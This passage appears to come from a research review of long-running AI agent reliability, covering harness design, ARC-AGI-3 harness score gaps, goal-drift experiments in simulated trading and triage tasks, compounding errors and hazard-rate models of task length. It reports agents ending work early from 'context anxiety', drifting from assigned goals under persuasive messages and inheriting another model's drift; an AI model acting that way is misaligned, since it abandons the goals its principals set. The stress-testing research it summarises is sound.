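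An earlier version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too soon as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a problem Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this because it continued the same session with a shortened history, but resetting to a fresh session with a handoff file did. With Claude Opus 4.5 the problem had largely disappeared, and *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". The engineer removed them and ran the whole build as one continuous session.

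That session still used automatic compaction, so the new model removed the need for a fresh start, but the history still had to be shortened. Context anxiety was a model behavior triggered by a limited window rather than a loss of information, and changing the model was enough to remove it.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into sprints, in which the agent built one feature at a time. In a test that produced a music program for the browser, the building agent worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The engineer kept a planning agent, because the builder attempted too little without it, and a separate checking agent, which still found missing features.

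These observations come from a handful of builds, which the engineer judged by using the finished programs. The harness and the model changed at around the same time, so it is unclear exactly how much each contributed. Early on, the engineer tried removing many parts at once, but the result did not perform as well as the original, and it was unclear which parts had mattered. After that, the engineer removed one part at a time.

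### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, reported a much larger difference between two ways of handling history. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compacts long conversations.

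The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the setting is the same. These are some of the scores that ARC Prize reports:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. The policy also keeps extra tools such as code execution switched off unless ARC Prize declares otherwise, so the Adapter's advantage doesn't come from letting Astra write programs to solve the games.

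Even so, the gap reflects more than overflow. A harness that discards the model's reasoning after each action causes a loss from the second action onwards, long before the window is full. OpenAI described this problem in July, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. In the official harness, the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not its earlier reasoning, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and replacing truncation with compaction raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI describes the changes as two successive improvements but published only their combined score.

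With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scores 61.5 points higher with the Adapter. If the model produces no hidden reasoning at that setting, the Adapter has none to preserve, so better handling of the visible conversation would have to explain most of the difference. This is only an inference from the setting's name, and a run with just one of the two features would be a better test.

Training may also widen the gap. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so Astra has had less practice with conditions like those in the Standard harness. A model trained to rely on its own notes might lose less. ARC Prize nevertheless regards the Standard harness as a fair test. It provides all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage with it.

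Poor handling of history also makes runs slower and more expensive. Among the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, the Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster. An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may still succeed by redoing it, so success rates alone can understate the loss.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the harness, noting that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Of the things ARC Prize varied, the handling of history was the one that limited this model's score on these games, and more reasoning could not make up for it.

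The result also supports the opposite reading, that good context management helped because the model was already able to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol had both retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's test and still scored only 38.3%, far below Astra. The public games are harder than those in Astra's official test, according to ARC Prize, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points. Astra also did far better than Sol in the Standard harness, where Sol's official score was 7.8%.

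Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, complicates this reading with a report that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 using the harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If the result holds under ARC Prize's conditions, a model with a low official score may also have been able to solve nearly all of the benchmark. For now the figure is the vendor's own, and a harness can supply more than memory.

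## Do agents lose hold of their goal during long runs?

An agent can stop working on what the user asked for even with its whole history in context. In experiments, strong models from 2025 rarely drift from their goal when they start with a clean history, but many continue to drift when given a history in which another model had already drifted. It is harder to tell how often this spoils ordinary work, partly because people use "goal drift" for several different failures.

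### Four kinds of goal loss

Suppose an agent is asked to build itself a search tool for a large program. The tool should help the agent fix bugs faster and must never change the program's files. The agent should also write a one-page manual at the end.

An agent told to write a manual may forget the instruction. If the harness compacts the history halfway through the run and the summary omits the instruction, the agent finishes without writing the manual.

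The agent may also stop following a constraint that is still in its context. The rule against changing files stays in the prompt, but at step 150 the agent adds a feature that writes an index into one of those files. It is still building a useful search tool, and it could repeat the rule if asked.

An agent can also mistake a subgoal for the goal, which some safety researchers call intrinsification. Faster searching was only meant to help the agent fix bugs faster. But after a long stretch of work on speed, the agent keeps cutting milliseconds from searches that are already fast enough and never checks whether it is fixing more bugs.

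The agent may instead copy the pattern of its recent actions. If it has added an option and run the tests forty times in a row, it may add a forty-first option even though the manual comes next in its plan. The earlier actions work like examples in the prompt. Self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its earlier ones, may be related.

Each kind of goal loss needs its own remedy. Restoring the missing text would solve the problem of the forgotten manual, but it wouldn't stop the agent from writing the index, because that rule was never missing. An agent that copies its recent actions may need a cleaner history more than a restated goal.

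### A stock trader with two goals

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, which represented three months, the agent received a budget and growth forecasts for several stocks, looked up the companies' emissions with a tool, and then traded. The fast-growing stocks were heavy emitters and the clean ones barely grew, so no stock was good for both profit and the climate.

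The researchers pushed the agent away from its goal in two ways. In the first, they sent it news articles and emails that favored the other goal, such as a complaint from a pension fund that green investing was hurting retirees. The messages continued for 30 steps but never told the agent to change its goal.

In the second, called goal switching, the agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Nobody announced the switch, so the agent had to check the fund's size itself. The researchers scored the ten steps after the fund reached the target. Some runs combined the switch with the hostile messages.

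The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no earlier investments. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks matching its goal, then

drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if this is negative.

An agent that invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test scores 0.2. A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much more of the final portfolio is in the wrong stocks than in the baseline. It detects when an agent buys the right stocks but never sells the wrong ones. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and Arike and colleagues averaged them over 20 runs. Because negative differences count as zero, chance variation can only raise the average, so very small scores are weak evidence of drift.

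When the system prompt stated the goal in one plain sentence, the hostile messages caused substantial drift. Scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. With the profit goal, the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more (over 0.9) than Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini (0.5 to 0.6). Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and to ignore emissions nearly eliminated the drift.

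This drift doesn't look much like the agent gradually forgetting its goal. A fund manager told only to maximise profit might reasonably listen to its clients. The messages also worked best when they appealed to the model's helpfulness. The baseline runs used the stronger prompt, so some of the measured drift may come from the difference in wording.

Agents drifted more when their goal was switched, even though all of those runs used an explicit prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. With no hostile messages, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch, but it kept more of the wrong stocks the longer the first phase had lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched to the new goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Its score for drift through action was zero in all 240 runs with a goal switch, and even in the hardest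 condition it only occasionally failed to sell the wrong stocks.

Arike and colleagues also asked each model at the end what its goal was. In the runs that combined both kinds of pressure, Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority. GPT-4o mini therefore seems to have mistaken the subgoal for its goal, though it may just have been describing the behavior it saw in its own history.

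Three further experiments looked for the cause, using first phases of up to 32 steps:

- **Distance from the goal.** The researchers replaced the whole first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than before for every model, except for Haiku's failure to sell. Du and colleagues found that blank filler made models worse at solving problems, but here it had little effect on which goal they pursued.
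- **Copying.** They kept the user messages from the first phase but replaced all of the agent's replies and tool calls with random text. Drift rose with the number of these meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected.
- **Swapped histories.** GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over after a first phase played by Sonnet. Sonnet, taking over from GPT-4o mini, drifted through action for the first time. A large gap between the two models remained, and most of the differences between a model's own and swapped histories were not statistically significant.

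Arike and colleagues conclude that copying matters more than distance, but they call the evidence from the random-text experiment "only suggestive" because most of the correlations were not significant. Another weakness of that experiment is that an agent copying gibberish can't call its tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing the rival goal.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

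Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models and developed the idea of swapped histories. They scored the agent's current holdings, so that an agent which corrected itself could return to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right stocks − wrong stocks) / total budget.

A fully invested portfolio with 75% in the right stocks therefore scores 0.25. When the goal was profit and the models received hostile messages for 30 steps, every newer model's score stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted.

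They then gave each newer model the history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted towards clean stocks, and had that model continue the run for ten steps. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then pursue profit. A newer model took over ten steps into the profit phase.

A further test used each model's own history. The model sought profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. The table shows which models reliably followed the system prompt in each case.

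| Model | Recovered from a drifting history | Recovered after a 16-step first phase | Recovered after a 32-step first phase | Followed the edited goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | No | No | No | Mostly |
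| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

A "no" can mean a mild or a severe failure. When they took over the drifting run, Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning generally drifted further. Claude and Gemini with reasoning usually identified the correct goal but did not fully act on it. After the 32-step phase, most models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the clean stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought.

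Results also varied a good deal across each model's ten runs. The first column depends on a single drifting history, so a different history might have changed which models recovered.

Some of the failures to sell may come from unclear instructions. In a goal-switching run without an inherited history, Qwen3 noted that it was now in the profit phase and identified two poor stocks it could sell, but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues had already tried to prevent this by adding a line to the system prompt that said the budget included earlier investments. When they removed the line in the drifting-history test, GPT-5-mini no longer kept fully to the goal, most other models did about the same or slightly worse, and Gemini without reasoning did marginally better.

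Models that are better at ranking their instructions do not always resist drift better. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over later user messages, an ordering called the instruction hierarchy. Menon and colleagues tested whether models follow it by setting profit as the goal in the system prompt and then sending a user message that asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3 came next but readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, but they had no trouble following an edited system prompt. Gemini with reasoning was also one of only two models to recover after the 16-step phase.

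The hierarchy test therefore predicted drift poorly. This may be because the test sets one instruction against another, whereas an inherited history also contains a long series of actions that the model can follow as precedent.

For a self-improving agent, these results mean that a better model may not correct what an earlier version did. If the new version resumes from the full transcript, it sees many examples of the old behavior. Starting a fresh session with the original request and the current files would remove most of those examples. But the new version would still inherit whatever the old one built, and it might leave a harmful tool or rule in place while doing sensible new work, much as the trading agents kept stocks they should have sold. Checking inherited tools against the original request would address this more directly. Neither study tested notes or summaries, which may pass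 on less of the old behavior than a transcript.

Inherited drift also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the agent managed an emergency-room queue and had to put insured patients first while messages urged it to go by medical need. Most models given GPT-4o-mini's history recovered. Only Qwen3 still drifted notably after the hostile messages, and only Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning failed to recover fully after a goal switch. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. A model that moves a dying patient ahead of insured ones may also be refusing to follow its goal rather than losing track of it.

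The main limitation of both studies is that the agent chooses between only two goals, and the right action is nearly always clear. In real work, an agent building a search tool, for example, has to weigh speed against accuracy and development time. A gradual change in how it weighs them would be harder to notice, so drift could be more common in real work than in these tests. But few real agents receive a steady stream of messages urging them to abandon their task. The drift scores therefore can't be read as failure rates for ordinary use.

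### How often drift causes failure in ordinary work

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested agents on live websites. They split each of 56 tasks into two parts. After the agent finished the first part, they added records of unrelated tasks to its history until the history reached a set length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. They also moved the agent to the last page of the last unrelated task. Then they gave it the second part, worded so that it depended on the first. For example, if the first part was to find hotels near a particular airport, the second might be to find restaurants near "that airport".

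Chung and colleagues report that adding the unrelated records cut success from 40–50% to below 10%, but the size of the drop depended on the model. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, while that of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. They say agents failed mainly by getting stuck in loops and losing track of the task.

To see where runs went wrong, they checked whether the agent ever got back to the right website. The table shows the percentage of runs with each result, with all tested lengths combined.

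| Model | Succeeded | Found the right site but failed | Never found the right site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama 4 | 17.1 | 42.9 | 40.0 |
| o4-mini | 21.7 | 37.4 | 40.9 |

For three of the four models in the table, most failed runs never got back to the right site, which Chung and colleagues count as a retrieval failure. Albayaydh and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agents lost track of their objective rather than mainly failing to retrieve information, but the table doesn't support such a clear distinction.

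In most of these runs, the agent continued the latest unrelated task. For instance, an agent that should have been looking for a map of a Six Flags theme park kept searching for restaurants on Yelp. It may have been unable to find the earlier site in its history, or it may have been copying its recent actions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the second request deliberately left out information. A better test of goal loss would be to repeat the whole task in the second request and see whether the agent still continued the unrelated task.

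One agent returned to the right site, a cruise company's, but forgot that it needed trips from Miami to the Bahamas and stopped after a general search. Chung and colleagues also found no clear trend in the mix of error types as the history grew. If losing the goal caused a growing share of failures, we might expect that mix to change.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail at tasks involving websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robot arms. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest to 7% on the longest, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 4%.

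A language model then sorted the failed runs into seven categories, two of which resemble forgetting an instruction and dropping a constraint. "Memory limitation" means the agent no longer had the information it needed. "Catastrophic forgetting" mostly means the agent ignored a constraint that was still in its context.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and both of these memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But their published breakdowns are by type of work and by model, not by task length, and they barely support the claim about forgetting. Planning errors made up 64.9% of GPT's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of GPT's and 2.2% of Claude's. Forgetting and false assumptions together made up only about 2.5% of GPT's failures and at most 4.4% of Claude's.

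Some goal loss may be counted under other categories. In the operating-system tasks, 25.9% of failures were "instruction" errors, which include overlooking an exception in the request. A planning error can also come from a forgotten constraint. Even so, these figures give little reason to think that agents often abandon their goal while remaining competent.

The labels are uncertain. Two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs and reached a kappa of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model reached 0.84 with one human annotator, also on 40 runs. If forgetting causes only a few percent of failures, 40 runs would include one or two cases, too few to show whether the model labels them correctly.

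Wang and colleagues attribute 27.5% of all failures to memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions, but they report 20.8% for GPT and 6.6% for Claude, and the combined share can't exceed the higher of the two. One caption also names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the models described in the text.

One published example shows how hard it is to label an agent's failure. An agent was checking a file of error counts when it suddenly counted the files in /etc, an unrelated system folder. Wang and colleagues label this an accumulation of earlier errors and describe it as gradual drift. Agents in two of their other examples also switch abruptly to counting files in /etc. The runs may have shared something that prompted the switch, such as a worked example in the instructions, in which case the agents were copying a pattern.

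Stopping early can look like goal loss too. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes an agent that had to find every product meeting certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped without checking the rest of the catalog. It was still working on the right task but mistook a partial search for a complete one. Such mistakes became more common as the context grew.

### Reminding the agent of its goal

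The simplest reminder is a firmer statement of the goal at the start. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, this nearly stopped drift under hostile messages, but it was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. Reminders during the run may also help. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it was given Sonnet's history, possibly because Sonnet's written reasoning kept referring to the final goal. But that history also contained better examples to copy, which may instead explain the improvement.

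Chung and colleagues tried something closer to a repeated reminder. Before each action, a separate call to the model summarised the parts of the history relevant to the current task, and the harness added this summary to the context. At 150,000 tokens, these summaries modestly improved the success of Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In one case, an agent that had been looping on an unrelated task returned to the right one. In a few others, the summary was relevant but the agent continued with the unrelated task.

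A harness can also learn what to put in the reminder. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a trained context manager that edits an agent's history during research tasks. In successful runs, the manager often added a short list just after the user's request, without being told to. The list covered the task's requirements, unresolved constraints, rejected answers and failed searches. With Kimi, an open model that repeated itself in 42.6% of its tool-use steps, the manager sharply reduced the number of runs that reached the step limit. But it also deleted redundant tool results, so the improvement can't be attributed to the list alone.

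None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing the agent its goal again. A cleaner test would insert the original request every 20 steps in some runs and unrelated text of the same length in others. The result would probably depend on how the agent loses its goal. Several models in Menon and colleagues' experiments could already name the right goal, so repeating it might add little. GPT-5-mini improved when the prompt included a specific rule that old investments counted as part of the budget. A list of unfinished duties and rules to check may therefore help the agent building a search tool more than repeating the overall goal.

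## How do errors build up over a long chain of steps?

An agent that keeps to its goal can still fail because of one small mistake in a long run. If every step carries the same risk, a short formula gives the chance of finishing. In experiments, the risk often changes during a run, partly because models become more error-prone once their history contains mistakes. Several researchers have tried to infer the risk from how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but the same curve can fit a risk that falls, stays level or rises.

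### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of getting through t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length of chain that the agent completes at that rate:

t = ln s / ln p.

| Step accuracy | Steps completed at 50% success | Steps completed at 90% success |
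|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without an error. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show in a test of single steps, yet it takes the agent from 69 steps to 138. The next doubling needs only another quarter of a percentage point, and the one after that an eighth. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that scores on short tests can therefore level off while the length of chain a model can complete keeps doubling.

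They also state the formula's two assumptions, neither of which holds for real agents: accuracy is the same at every step and independent of earlier steps, and the agent never corrects a mistake.

An agent can complete more steps if it corrects its mistakes. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step catches nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do any damage, its effective error rate is 0.1% and it has an even chance of completing 693 steps. Without repair, any constant error rate above zero makes failure almost certain over a long enough chain. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gives the exact chance of failure after K steps as 1 − (1 − q)^K, where q is the constant error rate.

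Another way to lower the error rate is to have the model answer each step several times and take the majority answer. With three independent answers, each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, so the agent has even odds of completing about 2,300 steps without an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task by splitting it up, checking for errors locally and voting. By the formula, a system needs to average no more than one uncorrected error per 1.4 million steps to have at least even odds of completing a chain that long.

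The calculation for voting depends on the answers being independent. When Sinha and colleagues had a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, vote on every step of a long addition task, the model improved only marginally. Answers from the same model with the same history probably share many mistakes.

A model may also be poor at finding its own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at correcting unaided. The survey finds that correction works better when it relies on more than the model's own judgment. A coding agent that can run tests may therefore fix far more errors than one that only rereads its reasoning, and the formula would underestimate how long a chain of steps it can complete.

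### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how reliably a model carries out steps when it doesn't have to plan them or know anything special. Their prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −5, the right replies to those two words are 12 and 7. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), any errors are in execution.

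They gave this task to seven open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would do equally well. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones already knew how to do the step, so size improved reliability here rather than knowledge.

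The researchers also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell as the run went on. The cause could be the growing context or the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies are right, any drop since the first turn comes from the length of the context. If accuracy drops further as the share of wrong replies rises, the model is self-conditioning.

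Both effects appeared. Larger models suffered less from the first, but size did not eliminate the second. With a clean history, three very large models (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers planted more errors in the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and a list of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. The trading agents that copied their own earlier purchases may have been doing something similar.

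Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 with a history of only wrong answers as with a history containing no errors. This could be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right instead of continuing a pattern, or because the history leaves out their earlier reasoning, so each turn gets a fresh start. Asking ordinary models to write out their working did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

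Trimming the history also helped Gemma 3 12B, which did better the fewer of its latest turns it was shown. This works on this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. Trimming also shortens the context, so it's unclear which of the two effects it reduced. Telling models to recheck their totals at every turn had mixed results. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

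Self-conditioning matters less than the experiment might suggest for tasks that require a perfect run. It starts only after the first mistake, so it can't change the chance of a perfect run. The 15-turn limit of Qwen3-32B, for instance, must have another cause. The effect matters when an agent can continue after an error. Suppose an agent has a 1% error rate that rises to 5% after its first mistake. Over 100 steps, its chance of a perfect run is still 37%, but it makes about 2.5 mistakes on average, each of which it may have to repair, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%. A harness might keep the error rate down by removing failed attempts from the history once the agent has learned what it can from them.

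How often this happens in more realistic work is uncertain. Sinha and colleagues went through a published set of failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run collapsed. They estimate that failures similar to self-conditioning made up

- about 20% on GAIA, which asks questions that require web searches and other tools,
- about 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores,
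- about 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

In one WebShop run, the agent got stuck in an endless loop of rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it has no better idea, which would be a limit of capability. Nobody reran these agents with the mistakes removed from their history to see whether they would then succeed. Sinha and colleagues warn that judging which steps were correct on such tasks is subjective, and say they built an artificial task for this reason.

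The experiments also used models from 2025. Leading models now usually reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than it was. However, Qwen3 was the only family of thinking models tested with planted errors.

### Which ability fails first

An agent's earlier output might hurt its performance even if that output contains no errors. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model gets worse as its own output accumulates, even when that output is unrelated to the current problem. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several abilities separately within the same run to see which ones get worse.

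The model had to keep a ledger of 400 records, each with a four-character code, two numbers and a random token. For each record, it had to write a line with a running count of the records, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead. Each step is easy on its own. The model's earlier answers, right or wrong, stayed in the history.

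Serval reports the results as hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. For Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, the three abilities behaved quite differently over 20 runs:

- **Counting.** The model made no mistake in 8,000 steps.
- **Processing the current record.** Between 0.4% and 0.5% of steps had a wrong code or sum, with no clear trend, although Serval can't rule out that the rate doubled.
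- **Recognising duplicates.** The hazard rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

The model made two kinds of late error with duplicates. It missed duplicates that had first appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, though it recognised those from 5 or 40 steps earlier as well as before. It also mistook new codes for duplicates, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. Self-conditioning doesn't seem necessary to explain the rise, since errors still rose when Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, but that check included only five late errors on each of the two machines he used.

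Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every record, and the counter, which had never failed before, failed in all 20 runs. On one machine, 63% of all lines had the wrong count. Errors in processing the current record showed no clear change. Text meant to help also caused errors. A list of the codes seen so far cut duplicate errors to about a quarter on one machine but broke the counter in every run. Repeating the rules before every record led to a duplicate error within 25 steps in all eight runs on one machine, so a harness that repeats its instructions at every step may cause similar errors.

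In another test, at around step 100, Serval changed the count in one of the model's past lines to ten more than the true value. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a line before each message gave the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

This differs from the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured. A model that continues from 110 to 111 has carried an old mistake forward without making a new one, and their scoring would count the step as correct. An agent's history can therefore do harm by preserving a wrong value or by making fresh errors more likely. Correcting the value fixes the first problem but not necessarily the second.

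The exact reminder also worked when the irrelevant text was present. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 with added filler as long as the reminder, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never recovered, and four recovered but later went wrong again. These results support having the harness state the current facts often instead of leaving the model to work them out from its history. However, the experimenter supplied the reminders and always knew the true count. A self-improving agent would have to get the count from a program it can trust, and if its notes contain the wrong value, repeating them would spread the error.

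Larger models did better here too. After step 173, the hazard rate for duplicates fell from 1.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.16% for the 14-billion one and 0.05% for the 32-billion one. All three were small, compressed models from one family that answered without reasoning, and the count only went up by one each time. Sinha and colleagues found that a running sum goes wrong much sooner.

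### From steps to hours of work

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, runs each agent on many tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate at each task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a given success rate, usually 50%.

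Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simple rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. The rule assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the agent's half-life is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

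The rule is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps, and it can be used to calculate horizons at other success rates. Under it, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

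*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers another explanation for the same data. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. In the paper's simplified version, the task and the model are each assigned random numbers, with more numbers for longer tasks and stronger models. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. If the model has M numbers and the task has T, each of the M + T numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is M / (M + T). Doubling the length of a task at the 50% horizon therefore lowers the chance of success to a third, rather than a quarter. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

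A harness that checks each step could let agents complete longer tasks if they fail through an accumulation of small slips. Checking won't help much if they fail at one step that is too hard for them, because raw capability is then the limit. Assuming a constant failure rate leaves out recovery from small errors, while looking only at the hardest part of a task leaves out slips on easier parts. Ord replied that both explanations were probably part of the truth and that he saw his rule as a first approximation for others to improve on.

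### Does failure become less likely as a run goes on?

Within a year he had changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credited new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

success at length t = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets how the risk changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. They changed little between model generations, while λ improved a great deal. For people, k was about 0.37.

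The table compares the three curves for an agent with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard rate | Hardest part decides | Falling hazard rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Half | 71% | 67% | 63% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 9% | 6% |

The curves are close together near the 50% horizon, where METR's data are most informative, and differ most at very high success rates. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 99% horizon of almost nine minutes if its hazard rate is constant, but only about half a minute if k is 0.6. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, but he calls the horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

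*on economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is worse than having one agent retry, because each fresh agent starts again at the high initial hazard rate. This argument would count against harnesses that use sub-agents or start new sessions, but it holds only if the hazard rate really falls during a task.

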